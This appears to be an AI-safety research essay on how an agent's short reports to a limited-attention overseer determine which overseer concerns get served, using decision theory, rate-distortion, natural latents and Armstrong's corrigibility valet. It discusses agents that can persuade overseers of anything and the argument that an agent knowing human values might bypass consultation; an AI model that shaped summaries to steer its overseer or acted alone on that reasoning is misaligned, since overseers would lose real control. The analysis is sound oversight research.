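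Most of the detailed alarm's extra information separates healthy servers from leaking ones. The engineer can't use that information, because repairing a healthy server gains nothing. The detailed alarm also sounds for every corrupt disk and most leaks, so it often fails to distinguish the two faults that need different repairs.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because garbling blurs a message after it is sent, while here the blurring affects the input and changes which states the noise makes hard to tell apart. An agent that can send accurate messages avoids the problem by naming the fault.

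### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory starts with a tolerable amount of error and looks for the shortest description that stays within it. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, apply this approach to text. For a text *T* of length ℓ(*T*), with average length *L̄*, and a summary *M*, they define

$$R(D)=\min_{p(m\mid t)}\frac{1}{\bar L}\,I\big(T;M\mid \ell(T)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[d(T,M)]\le D.$$

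This is a lower bound on the length of the summaries, relative to the texts, when the average distortion is at most *D*. In their experiments, it was a plausible lower bound for popular summarizers. But to calculate it, someone must first supply the function *d*, which scores how badly each summary represents each text.

Arda and Yener illustrate the definitions with four equally likely texts that contain zero, one, two and three 1s. The possible summaries contain the same numbers of 1s. Each 1 left out adds 1 to the distortion, while a summary with too many 1s has a distortion of 5, however many are extra. If the summarizer may use only the shortest summary, "0", and the longest, "111", the best policy is to send "111" for the text with three 1s and "0" for the rest. The average distortion is then (0 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

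If each 1 stands for a fault in a proposal, this measure penalizes inventing a fault more than omitting one. An overseer who fears missed faults might reverse the penalties, setting them at 1 for each invented fault and 5 for any omission. The best policy is then to send "0" only if there are no faults and "111" otherwise. The average distortion is again 0.75, but the report now shows whether there are any faults instead of whether there are three.

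Distortion can also be defined as a reader's loss, meaning the utility of the best action in a state minus the utility of the action the summary leads them to take. An agent can then use rate-distortion theory to find good summaries for that reader, but not to decide which reader to choose.

### Protecting the reader a summary serves worst

An agent could limit how much any reader loses instead of measuring information. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) motivates this by noting that Blackwell's comparison is deliberately demanding, since a single decision problem can make it fail. Someone replacing a data provider may only want to know the most value they could lose by switching.

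The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of this in 1964, called deficiency. Suppose a reader receives σ and tries to imitate someone who receives τ. They pick a rule γ that turns each message of σ into a message of τ, possibly at random. In each state, the imitation error is the largest difference between the real and imitated probabilities of any set of messages. The deficiency of σ relative to τ is the smallest achievable error in the worst state:

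$$\delta(\sigma,\tau)=\min_{\gamma}\max_s\Big\|\tau(\cdot\mid s)-\sum_m\gamma(\cdot\mid m)\,\sigma(m\mid s)\Big\|.$$

The deficiency is zero exactly when τ is a garbling of σ. Another version averages the error over states using a prior, and *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) uses it to state Le Cam's randomization theorem. With error measured from 0 to 1, the averaged deficiency is at most ε exactly when no reader with that prior loses more than ε times the gap between their highest and lowest utilities. *On Experiments* (2025) describes the theorem as a quantitative version of Blackwell's.

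A reader has to name the state to imitate the full report. With two messages and four equally likely states, they can be right at most half the time, and every division of the states into two groups lets them reach that limit. The averaged deficiency is therefore 1/2 for all seven one-bit partitions, including "do price and danger point the same way?", which is useless to the cost, harm and strict readers.

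The worst-state version does separate them. An even split lets the reader name each state correctly with probability 1/2, so its deficiency is 1/2. A message that singles out one state leaves three others, and the reader names at least one of these correctly at most a third of the time, so its deficiency is 2/3. The three even splits rank first, as they did with mutual information.

In the migration example, if all combinations of the 2,000 answers are equally likely, a reader given any fifty has a 2^−1950 chance of guessing the rest correctly. The averaged deficiency is therefore almost 1 whichever fifty the agent reports. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a related result, that compressed data can serve every later problem well only if someone could reconstruct the original from it with little chance of error. Nobody could reconstruct all 2,000 answers that reliably from a report of fifty.

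The guarantee also depends on how we compare readers' stakes. Multiplying a loss function by a large constant can make any small difference look large, so van Rooyen and Williamson divide by the largest possible loss. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) measures the imitation error in bits, and its bound is also proportional to the largest loss. In the vaccine example, the physician's utilities span 1,000 and the vet's span 10. A deficiency of 0.01 allows the physician to lose up to 10 and the vet up to 0.1, and treating these losses as equally bad is a judgement about whose losses matter.

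An agent can get a more definite answer by listing the readers it wants to protect. If these are the cost, harm and strict readers, "both cheap and safe?" has the highest worst-case value. It is worth 0.25 to each of them, and every other one-bit partition is worth 0 to at least one of them.

The agent could instead minimize the largest regret, meaning the difference between what a reader gets and what the full facts would give them. All four messages that single out one state, including "both cheap and safe?", have a largest regret of 0.25. One of them, "cheap but harmful?", is useless to the strict reader, but that reader's regret is only 0.25 because the full facts are worth only 0.25 to them. An agent therefore has to decide whether it is worse for a reader to end up with nothing or to miss a large gain.

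The list of readers matters too. An inquiry reader gains 1 by opening an inquiry if the proposal is expensive and harmful, loses 1 by opening one in any other state, and gets 0 by doing nothing. A one-bit message cannot help both this reader and the strict one, even if the agent can randomize.

To prove this, write *m*(*s*) for the probability of sending message *m* in state *s*, and label the states CS, CH, ES and EH by price and danger. A message *m* gives the strict reader a reason to approve only if

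$$m(\mathrm{CS})>m(\mathrm{CH})+m(\mathrm{ES})+m(\mathrm{EH}).$$

A message *n* gives the inquiry reader a reason to open an inquiry only if

$$n(\mathrm{EH})>n(\mathrm{CS})+n(\mathrm{CH})+n(\mathrm{ES}).$$

One message can't do both, since it would have to be more likely in CS than in EH and also less likely. So *m* and *n* must be the two different messages, and their probabilities add up to 1 in every state. Adding the inequalities gives

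$$m(\mathrm{CS})+n(\mathrm{EH})>2+m(\mathrm{EH})+n(\mathrm{CS}).$$

The left side is at most 2 and the right side is at least 2, so this is impossible.

When the list of readers includes the inquiry reader, every one-bit message has a worst-case value of 0, the same as sending nothing. The four messages that single out one state still tie, each with a largest regret of 0.25. One of them helps the strict reader, one helps the inquiry reader, and the other two help neither.

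### Averages and majorities

An average counts every reader's value for a summary, not only the lowest, but its ranking can depend on how each reader's utilities are scaled. Across the cost, harm and strict readers, the values add up to 0.75 for "both cheap and safe?" and 0.5 for "cheap?". If we multiply the cost reader's utilities by four, the totals become 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 for "both cheap and safe?" and 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 for "cheap?", which reverses the ranking. The cost reader still makes the same choices, so an agent that observed only those choices couldn't tell which scale to use.

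The agent could adopt a convention, such as that the full facts are worth 1 to everyone. This makes "both cheap and safe?" worth 2 and "cheap?" worth 1. The convention implies that a perfect report matters equally to each reader, which would be strange to assume about the vet and the physician. The agent must also decide how many readers of each type to count. With the original utilities, three cost readers, one harm reader and one strict reader get 1.5 in total from "cheap?" and 1.25 from "both cheap and safe?".

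Averaging over all possible utility functions still requires these choices, because an average needs a probability for each function. One apparently impartial method is to draw the utility of each of two actions in each state independently from the same normal distribution. If a message leaves *g* equally likely states open, the total utility of an action across those states has a standard deviation proportional to √*g*, so the expected gain from choosing the better action is also proportional to √*g*. We can then compare partitions by adding up √*g* over their groups.

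- An even split scores √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83.
- A message that singles out one state scores 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73.

The even splits tie for first again. This method gives equal weight to a reader who needs to know whether price and danger favor the same decision and one who needs to know whether the proposal is harmful. The agent can change the distribution if it thinks the second kind of reader is more common, but then it is using a belief about what people value.

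An agent might choose whichever summary most readers prefer, to avoid comparing the sizes of different readers' gains, but majority preferences don't always produce a ranking. Suppose a proposal may be cheap or expensive, safe or harmful, and prompt or late, with all combinations equally likely. Each reader makes separate decisions about price, danger and delay, and guesses each one right half the time without information. The table shows how much a correct decision is worth to each reader.

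| Reader | Price | Danger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The agent can answer one of the three questions, and each reader gains half the amount in that question's column. Ana and Cleo prefer "cheap?" to "safe?", Ana and Ben prefer "safe?" to "prompt?", and Ben and Cleo prefer "prompt?" to "cheap?". Whichever question the agent answers, two of the three readers would have preferred the same alternative. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which arises for utility functions as well as voters. Adding up the gains can't produce a cycle, but it brings back the problem of scale.

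### Readers who agree about which states are higher

The agent can make some comparisons by assuming only the general shape of its readers' preferences. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022) explain in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* that Blackwell's order leaves most pairs of experiments unranked because it allows every utility function. The statistician Erich Lehmann obtained a more complete order in 1988 by restricting attention to monotone decisions, in which states and actions are both ordered and a higher state never weakens the case for a higher action. For example, the more damage a migration causes, the stronger the case for restoring the old system.

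In *The Value of Information and Dispersion*, Chi (2014) describes Lehmann's idea informally by saying that a more precise signal is more likely to be high when the state is high. For signals on a continuous scale, the exact test matches each value *y* of one signal with the value *x* of the other that is at the same percentile in a given state. The other signal is more precise if, for every *y*, *x* never falls as the state rises. Chi proves that, for three standard classes of monotone preferences, this ranking agrees with the ranking by value to every reader in the class.

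Di Tillio and colleagues give a test that also works for signals with only a few messages. Suppose damage is minor, moderate or severe with equal probability, and two reviews report "high" with these probabilities.

| Damage | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Severe | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Neither review is a garbling of the other. In any two-message garbling of review A, each message's probability under moderate damage would be halfway between its probabilities under minor and severe damage, and in review B it isn't. But review A is at least as good as review B for every reader whose decision is monotone. The test uses the ratio of each message's probability in one state to its probability in the next less severe state. Review A passes the test if review B's ratios always lie between review A's. From minor to moderate damage, review A's ratios are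 2.5 for "high" and 0.625 for "low", and review B's are both 1. From moderate to severe, review A's are 1.6 and 0.4, and review B's are 1.5 and about 0.67, so review A passes.

Only a reader whose decision isn't monotone can prefer review B. For example, someone who gains 1 by acting after minor or severe damage and loses 2 by acting after moderate damage gets nothing from review A and about 0.07 from review B. Hardly any overseer has such preferences about damage, so ignoring these preferences seems reasonable.

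*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) proves that an order has both a value interpretation and a garbling-like one exactly when it comes from a class of value functions that is closed under taking the larger of any two. Roughly, if the class contains two readers, it must also contain a reader who sees the message and then chooses which of their two decisions to face. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) allows every decision problem but restricts the rules by which readers may respond to messages, so it makes assumptions about readers' abilities instead of their values.

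Lehmann's order still requires readers to agree on which states are higher. Di Tillio and colleagues give the example of a firm that profits most under a centrist parliament, less under one dominated by the right, and least under one dominated by the left. The firm's investment decision is monotone if we rank the parliaments in that order, but political polls are designed to place them from left to right. Similarly, the cost reader has to rank "cheap and harmful" above "expensive and safe", and the harm reader has to do the reverse.

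Even readers who agree on how to order the states may need different summaries. The strict reader and the inquiry reader can both put "cheap and safe" at the top and "expensive and harmful" at the bottom, which makes both their decisions monotone. But the strict reader needs to know whether the state is the top one, the inquiry reader needs to know whether it is the bottom one, and no one-bit message helps them both.

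## Whether the structure of the world favours one summary

The proof that every partition is some reader's favourite treats the states as an unstructured list and allows readers to want anything. The strongest reply to this negative result is that actual readers share a world in which facts are connected. If the condition of forty components determined all 2,000 answers about the migration, forty bits would be enough for a lossless report. The report would fit on one page, and the agent would not have to choose which facts to include.

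Weaker connections help too. Suppose price and danger usually go together, so that 45% of proposals are cheap and safe, 45% are expensive and harmful, and each of the two mixed cases accounts for 5%. The values of the obvious one-bit messages are then as follows.

| Report | Cost reader | Harm reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap? | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe? | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both cheap and safe? | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
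| Full facts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Each reader still prefers a different message, but a harm reader who gets the cost message now loses only 0.1 compared with having the full facts. When price and danger were independent, that reader lost 0.5, which was all they could have gained.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more ambitious claim about the same kind of structure. *Natural Abstraction*, an online reference entry, states it in two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system is much simpler than the system itself, and the concepts people use are typically summaries of this sort. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same concepts.

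For example, writing a DNA molecule as a string in a four-letter alphabet discards the position of every atom, but the string is useful to doctors, plant breeders, detectives and historians of migration. One could also summarize the molecule by an MD5 hash, a 128-bit code calculated from the string that changes completely if one letter changes. The hash is useful for very little except checking whether two files are identical. The negative result guarantees that some reader prefers the hash, but an agent that knew nothing about its reader would be foolish to send it instead of the string.

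### Natural latents

The most developed mathematical version of the hypothesis concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, the different parts of the system are independent of each other.
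- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can work out the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice wants to be sure she can translate her latent into Bob's terms, meaning that his latent always determines the value of hers, whichever latent he uses. The main theorem is that she can be sure of this exactly when her latent is natural.

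The exact version has a short proof. If Alice's latent is natural, its value can be worked out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so Alice's latent must be independent of itself. This is possible only if no uncertainty about it remains, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob might use *X*₁ as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, or he might use *X*₂. For Alice to always be able to translate, *X*₁ and *X*₂ must therefore each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

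If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two latents differ only in the names of their values. A canonical summary is unique in the same sense.

Hardly anything outside a textbook meets the conditions exactly, so the theorems allow for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given the latent. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. With two parts, the uncertainty about Alice's latent once we know Bob's is at most

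$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}},$$

where the mediation error belongs to Bob's latent and the redundancy error to Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a case where Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then does the same again. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is almost fair, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, so the mediation error is zero. Anyone who models the coin by its bias can therefore infer whether Carol saw mostly heads, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so it is better to treat 1,000 tosses as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate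 parts.

A looser definition allows a latent to contain irrelevant noise, such as a temperature reading with a random digit added. Researchers did not know at first whether a noisy latent always has a noiseless counterpart that is nearly as good, and an attempted proof in 2025 contained an invalid step. In 2026 researchers proved, with the help of AI models, that it does for any two observables with finitely many values, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. Some function of the observables always has a total error of at most a constant times that of the noisy latent. The original constant was 1,771, and later proofs brought it below 7, though it has to be larger than 2. So if a noisy latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, some partition of the states has a total error below 0.07 bits.

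Natural latents don't always exist, and some carry no information. In the original four-state example, price and danger are independent. A constant then satisfies both conditions, since there is nothing to mediate and anything determines a constant. By the uniqueness result, every natural latent for the two is a constant, so a report of it would be blank. If price and danger always matched, the natural latent would be the answer to "cheap?", which would also be the answer to "safe?", and every reader would want it. In the 90% case, neither a constant nor the price is close to a natural latent. The constant leaves a mediation error of 0.53 bits, and the price has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits because the danger doesn't reliably reveal it. Yet the table showed that "cheap?" is a fairly good report for all three readers, so a summary can be useful to many people without being close to a natural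 latent.

### Evidence from separately trained models

Researchers can give the same inputs to separately trained neural networks and compare their representations to partly test whether different minds learn the same concepts. A network's representation of an input is the long list of numbers it turns that input into. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that representations become more alike as models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and Wentworth and Lorell cite their work as a sign that concepts converge in practice.

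*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. The answer also depends on the measure of similarity. A local measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of them by chance. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs.

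*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large models get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On global measures, the score expected by chance rises with the length of the models' representations. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report only the best match, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs, which destroys any real correspondence, and measured how far the true score exceeded the shuffled ones. The convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Models of images and text still agreed about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are.

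This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the selection of the best match among many layers can remove the trend in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

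Agreement about inputs may also stop short of decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and found that they represent their inputs similarly but differ in the processing that leads from the input to an answer. The match was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, so some of the similarity must come from the shared design of the networks. (Since size can inflate CKA, the exact figures deserve some caution.)

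The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker claim that fits this mixed evidence better. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because they faced similar pressures. Minds may arrive at similar concepts in the same way, and the similarity could be real and useful but still disappear under a different architecture or training method. An overseer and an AI agent differ in both architecture and training, so agreement between two neural networks is only indirect evidence about whether an overseer and an agent share concepts.

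The best-supported finding is that models agree about which things resemble each other. Two models may both place a memory leak closer to a full disk than to a stolen password. This agreement doesn't determine which of the three an agent should report to its overseer when there is room for only one. The models also didn't have to select one thing to represent, since their representations can hold a great many features at once.

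### Sharing words and choosing facts

If the hypothesis is true, and the agent and its overseer share every concept they need, the agent can write "the payment service will fail" and be understood. This is a gain because the mathematics of short summaries assumes that readers know what each message means. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agent and overseer would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

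But the agent also has to decide which sentences to write. The MD5 hash takes up 128 bits, the same as 64 letters of DNA. The letters are a better vocabulary than the hash, but a genome has billions of them, and a reader with room for 64 needs the right ones. A doctor testing for sickle-cell disease and a detective comparing two samples agree completely about the alphabet but need different stretches of the genome.

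The theorems about natural latents have the same limit. Suppose a reader cares about one part of a system only to predict another, as someone might use this month's failures to predict next month's. If an exact natural latent exists for the two parts, it is the minimal sufficient statistic, and therefore a canonical lossless summary for any such reader, as in the Gooder Regulator theorem. But if that summary is too long to read, the theorems do not determine what to cut.

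A natural latent also omits whatever is peculiar to one part. After 1,000 rolls of a die, the natural latent is approximately the die's bias, which is no help to someone who bet on the seventeenth roll. Overseers often need this kind of detail about a single part. An agent might truthfully report that a migration's components are in good condition overall, but its overseer may need to know about the one component that will delete customer records.

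The hypothesis is also less plausible for some concepts than for others. Trees are fairly distinct objects, so very different minds could learn to pick them out. The meanings of "fair" and "unacceptable" probably depend on human instincts and on the history of particular cultures. An overseer uses these concepts to decide whether to approve something, and an agent is less likely to acquire them than most other concepts just by modelling the physical world.

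### When every reader wants the same short report

A shared world can sometimes make every reader prefer the same lossy summary, which is impossible when utility can depend on any combination of state and action. The essay *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) obtains this result by assuming that readers care only about outcomes. A rule *T*(*s*,*a*), the same for everyone, gives the possibly random outcome of action *a* in state *s*, and each reader has a utility *u*(*w*) for every outcome *w*. Actions in different states can lead to the same outcome. Readers with different utilities can still need the same information, as when two people in a house both need to know which switch controls the heating even though they want different temperatures.

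One summary is then at least as good as another for every reader exactly when it gives them at least as much control, meaning that they can use the first to bring about any probabilities of outcomes they could bring about with the second. The second no longer has to be a garbling of the first. If the outcome includes both the state and the action, this comparison becomes the Blackwell order again. If it includes the action and the condition of some system, the readers are those of the Gooder Regulator theorem, who cannot all agree on any informative summary shorter than the lossless one.

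Agreement on a shorter summary requires more overlap between outcomes. We can describe the essay's example as the repair of a failed server. The server is in one of four regions and runs one of five software versions, and all twenty combinations are equally likely. A technician wants to restore it to one of ten configurations, and technicians disagree about which is best. They have two tools:

- The regional tool requires the correct region, and then works 99% of the time.
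- The version tool requires the correct version, and then always works.

If a tool doesn't work, the server stays down. Either tool can install any of the ten configurations.

With four messages, the best report for every technician names the region, which lets them install whatever they want 99% of the time. No other report does as well. Four messages allow at most four different responses, and each response works either in at most a quarter of the cases, where it still has a 1% risk of failure, or in a fifth of the cases with no risk. A report on the version would have to use the same message for two of the five versions, so a technician who relied on it would succeed only 80% of the time.

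With five messages, the best report for every technician names the version, and technicians who receive it always succeed. This report replaces the shorter one, which names the region, rather than adding to it. The two have no information in common because region and version are independent. If the agent kept the regional report and used the fifth message for an exception, such as "version 1, whatever the region", technicians would succeed only 99.2% of the time.

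All the technicians agree at both lengths, so the agent doesn't need to know which configuration its reader wants, but it does need to know how much the reader can take in. If it prepared the five-message report and then shortened it for a busier technician, it would produce the 80% report when it could have sent the 99% one.

In the essay's other example, agreement breaks down as the report gets longer. The server is again in one of four regions, but now it also holds a backup of exactly one of the ten configurations, and all forty combinations are equally likely. A technician who knows both the region and the backup can restore the backed-up configuration without risk. Trying to restore a backup that isn't there leaves the server down. To install any other configuration, the technician must use the regional tool.

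With four messages, every technician wants to know the region. With five, a technician who wants configuration 7 would use the extra message for servers in one of the regions that have a backup of configuration 7. A technician who wants configuration 3 has no use for that message and would prefer one about backups of configuration 3, so no five-message report is best for both.

Under the rules as stated, agreement returns only at forty messages, not at fourteen as the essay says. A technician who wants configuration 7 does as well as possible only if the report exactly identifies each of the four states with a backup of configuration 7, and doing this for all ten configurations means identifying every state. Fourteen messages would be enough if backups existed in only ten special cases, one for each configuration, because the report would then need one message for each region and one for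 each special case.

The disagreement in this example matters very little. The regional report gives every technician a 99% chance of success, and the full facts would raise it to 99.1%. The best longer reports keep the division into regions and add to it. If real decisions were like this, an agent could write a short report without knowing its overseer's goals, and the overseer would lose almost nothing.

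The essay acknowledges that its examples show agreement only because their author designed them to. Whether realistic environments have this structure remains open, and the model does not rule out cases where the best short and long reports are unrelated.

### Facts that serve most goals

An agent could settle for a report that suits most readers. Suppose one report would let a reader choose between configurations 1, 2 and 3, and another would let them choose between 4 and 5. A reader who most wants configuration 4 prefers the second report, so neither is better for everyone. But if all orders of preference among the five are equally likely, the reader's favourite has a 60% chance of being among the first three. The essay proves a general version of this. If the outcomes can be renamed so that everything attainable with one report becomes part of what is attainable with another, then the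 second report has at least as high an average value under every probability distribution over utility functions that the renaming leaves unchanged.

This explains fairly well why some facts seem useful whatever one wants. A working password or a map of the building lets a person bring about more outcomes, so it is useful for most goals. The essay connects this to the argument that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. The assumption that the distribution stays the same when outcomes are swapped is strong, however. If configuration 4 is the only one that preserves customers' data, nearly everyone wants it, and an agent that treated the five configurations alike would send the wrong report.

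The technicians all benefit from the same facts because they need to know how to get what they want. An overseer asked to approve a proposal must instead judge whether they want what they would get. In the four-state example, declining always leads to the same outcome, but approval leads to a different one in each state, such as a service that is cheap and harmful. Sharing a world therefore gives the cost reader and the harm reader no reason to want the same message.

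## Whether consulting an overseer requires already knowing their values

An agent that has to choose between the cost message and the harm message needs to know something about its overseer's values. But learning what the overseer wants was a main reason for consulting them. The circularity objection turns this into an argument that consulting is pointless whenever the report has to be short:

1. The overseer can't absorb everything the agent knows, so the agent has to summarize it.
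2. Which summary is best depends on the overseer's utility function.
3. To choose the best summary, the agent therefore has to know that utility function.
4. An agent that knows both the state and the overseer's utility function can work out the best action itself, so it has no need to ask.

Overseers have limited attention, and the best short summary of a decision depends on their utilities. But an agent can often choose that summary knowing only part of the utility function, and the part it doesn't know may be exactly what it would need to act alone. If choosing the summary required knowing the whole function, an agent could consult its overseer well only when it didn't need to.

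### Armstrong's valet

Stuart Armstrong presents a version of the objection in *The limits of corrigibility*, the essay about a valet who picks photographs for a billionaire writing his will. Armstrong complicates what seemed to be the best policy, asking the billionaire for his criteria. The billionaire may say that he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and has to decide whether to include evidence of it. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then. The valet could serve the present man, the past man or the man the billionaire imagines he used to be.

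In another variant, the billionaire wants to give his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasize administrative costs, health, animals or people close to home. All of these fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and each would lead to a different donation.

Armstrong argues that defining corrigible behaviour by a list of forbidden methods, such as tricks and threats, is useless against an agent that can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. We would instead have to compare what the human ends up believing and choosing with some ideal version of that outcome. An agent that can make this comparison has done "almost all the work" of establishing the human's values, and Armstrong asks why it shouldn't then act on them directly.

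Armstrong's essay allows some exceptions. An agent might identify a range of acceptable outcomes and let the human choose among them. It might also work out that the human should value whatever is in a certain safe, without itself knowing what the safe contains. Armstrong doubts that these exceptions change much, and recommends weaker forms of corrigibility mainly as a temporary measure until an AI has learned human values. Christiano replied that we can judge an agent by what it is trying to do and by whether the overseer wants to be influenced in the way the agent influences them. The safe example deserves more attention than Armstrong gives it, because it shows that an agent can know what a decision depends on and still be unable to make it.

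### When consulting gains nothing

The objection is correct in at least one simple case. Suppose the agent knows the proposal's state in the four-state example, but not whether its overseer is the cost reader or the harm reader. It assigns probability *p* ≥ 1/2 to the cost reader. If it acts alone, it compares the expected value of approving with the value of declining, which is 0.

| State | Expected value of approving | Choice |
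|---|---|---|
| Cheap and safe | *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 | Approve |
| Cheap and harmful | *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 | Approve |
| Expensive and safe | (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* | Decline |
| Expensive and harmful | −1 | Decline |

Each state has probability 1/4, so acting alone is worth (1 + 2*p* − 1)/4 = *p*/2.

If the agent consults its overseer with a one-bit message, "cheap?" is worth 0.5 to the cost reader and nothing to the harm reader, or *p*/2 on average. "Safe?" is worth (1 − *p*)/2 on average, and a message that singles out one state is worth 0.25 to both readers. Neither is better than *p*/2, because *p* is at least 1/2. The best one-bit consultation is therefore worth exactly as much as acting alone, while a two-bit report of the full facts would be worth 0.5. At *p* = 0.8, the agent gets 0.4 whether it sends the best one-bit message or acts alone, which is 0.1 less than it would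 get from the full report.

By choosing to report the price, this agent has already decided whose concerns will count. Whether or not it consults its overseer, a reader who cares about cost gets everything the summary could have given them, and a reader who cares about harm gets nothing.

### Knowing which facts matter

The next example replaces the harm reader with a spender, a manager who has a budget to use up before the end of the year. The spender loses 1 by approving a cheap proposal and gains 1 by approving an expensive one, which are the cost reader's payoffs with the signs reversed. The agent assigns equal probability to the overseer being the cost reader or the spender.

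In every state, approving would gain 1 for either the cost reader or the spender and lose 1 for the other, so acting alone is worth 0. But if the agent reports "cheap" or "expensive", the cost reader approves the cheap proposals, the spender approves the expensive ones, and each gets 0.5. The agent has written the best possible summary with no idea which decision it will lead to.

The agent needs to know that the price matters to the overseer, but not whether it counts for or against an action. If the agent assigns probability *q* ≥ 1/2 to the overseer being the cost reader, acting alone is worth *q* − 1/2 and asking is worth 1/2. Asking therefore gains 1 − *q*, which is positive unless the agent is certain.

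An agent may also be unsure both which attribute the overseer cares about and whether they prefer more or less of it. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer cares about price and 1 − *p* the probability that they care about danger. In each case, they are equally likely to prefer more or less of it. For example, someone collecting harmful proposals to test a safety filter would prefer the dangerous ones. Three kinds of uncertainty give the following values.

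| What the agent doesn't know | Acting alone | Best one-bit message | Full facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fact matters | *p*/2 | *p*/2 | 0.5 |
| Which way the price counts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | *p*/2 | 0.5 |

Overseers whose preferences are exact opposites are rare, but the same thing happens whenever they have different thresholds. In the vaccine example, using a lot with a 2% risk of contamination was worth −19 to the physician and 0.8 to the vet. An agent that thinks its overseer is equally likely to be either one expects an average of −9.1 from using the lot, so it would discard the lot and get 0. If it instead reports "2%", the vet uses the lot and the physician doesn't, for an average of 0.4. To write this report, the agent needs to know that both care about contamination, but not how much.

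Suppose an overseer of the large migration cares about only one of the 2,000 answers, in one of two directions. There are 4,000 equally likely possibilities, so identifying the right one takes about twelve bits. Eleven of those bits identify which answer matters. By this count, Armstrong is right that the agent needs to know nearly all of the overseer's values before it can write a good summary. But the last bit is the direction the overseer prefers, which corresponds to what is in the safe. Without it, the agent gains nothing on average by acting alone.

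This argument works only if the overseer can supply the missing bit. The spender can, because they know they have a budget to use up. But the billionaire who wants to learn about charities doesn't yet know what he wants, and the valet's lesson will partly determine it. The model can't represent this, because every reader in it has a fixed utility function before the message arrives. Armstrong's objection is most convincing here, and leaving the direction open isn't enough to make a summary neutral for overseers like him.

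### When the best summary is a recommendation

If the agent knows the reader's whole utility function, consulting the reader is completely circular. With two actions, the best one-bit message is a recommendation of which action to take. An accurate recommendation leads to the best action in every state, so it is worth as much as the full facts. If the reader is never indifferent, any other one-bit message worth this much must also separate the states in which they should approve from those in which they should decline, so it is the same recommendation with different labels. For example, the answer to "Cheap?" is a recommendation to the cost reader, and the answer to "both cheap and safe?" is a recommendation to the strict reader.

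Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove a more general result that also covers senders and readers with different goals. Whatever a sender can achieve with some signal, it can also achieve with one that recommends an action the reader will follow. This is because merging two messages that lead a reader to the same action doesn't change what the reader does, so the sender needs at most one message for each action.

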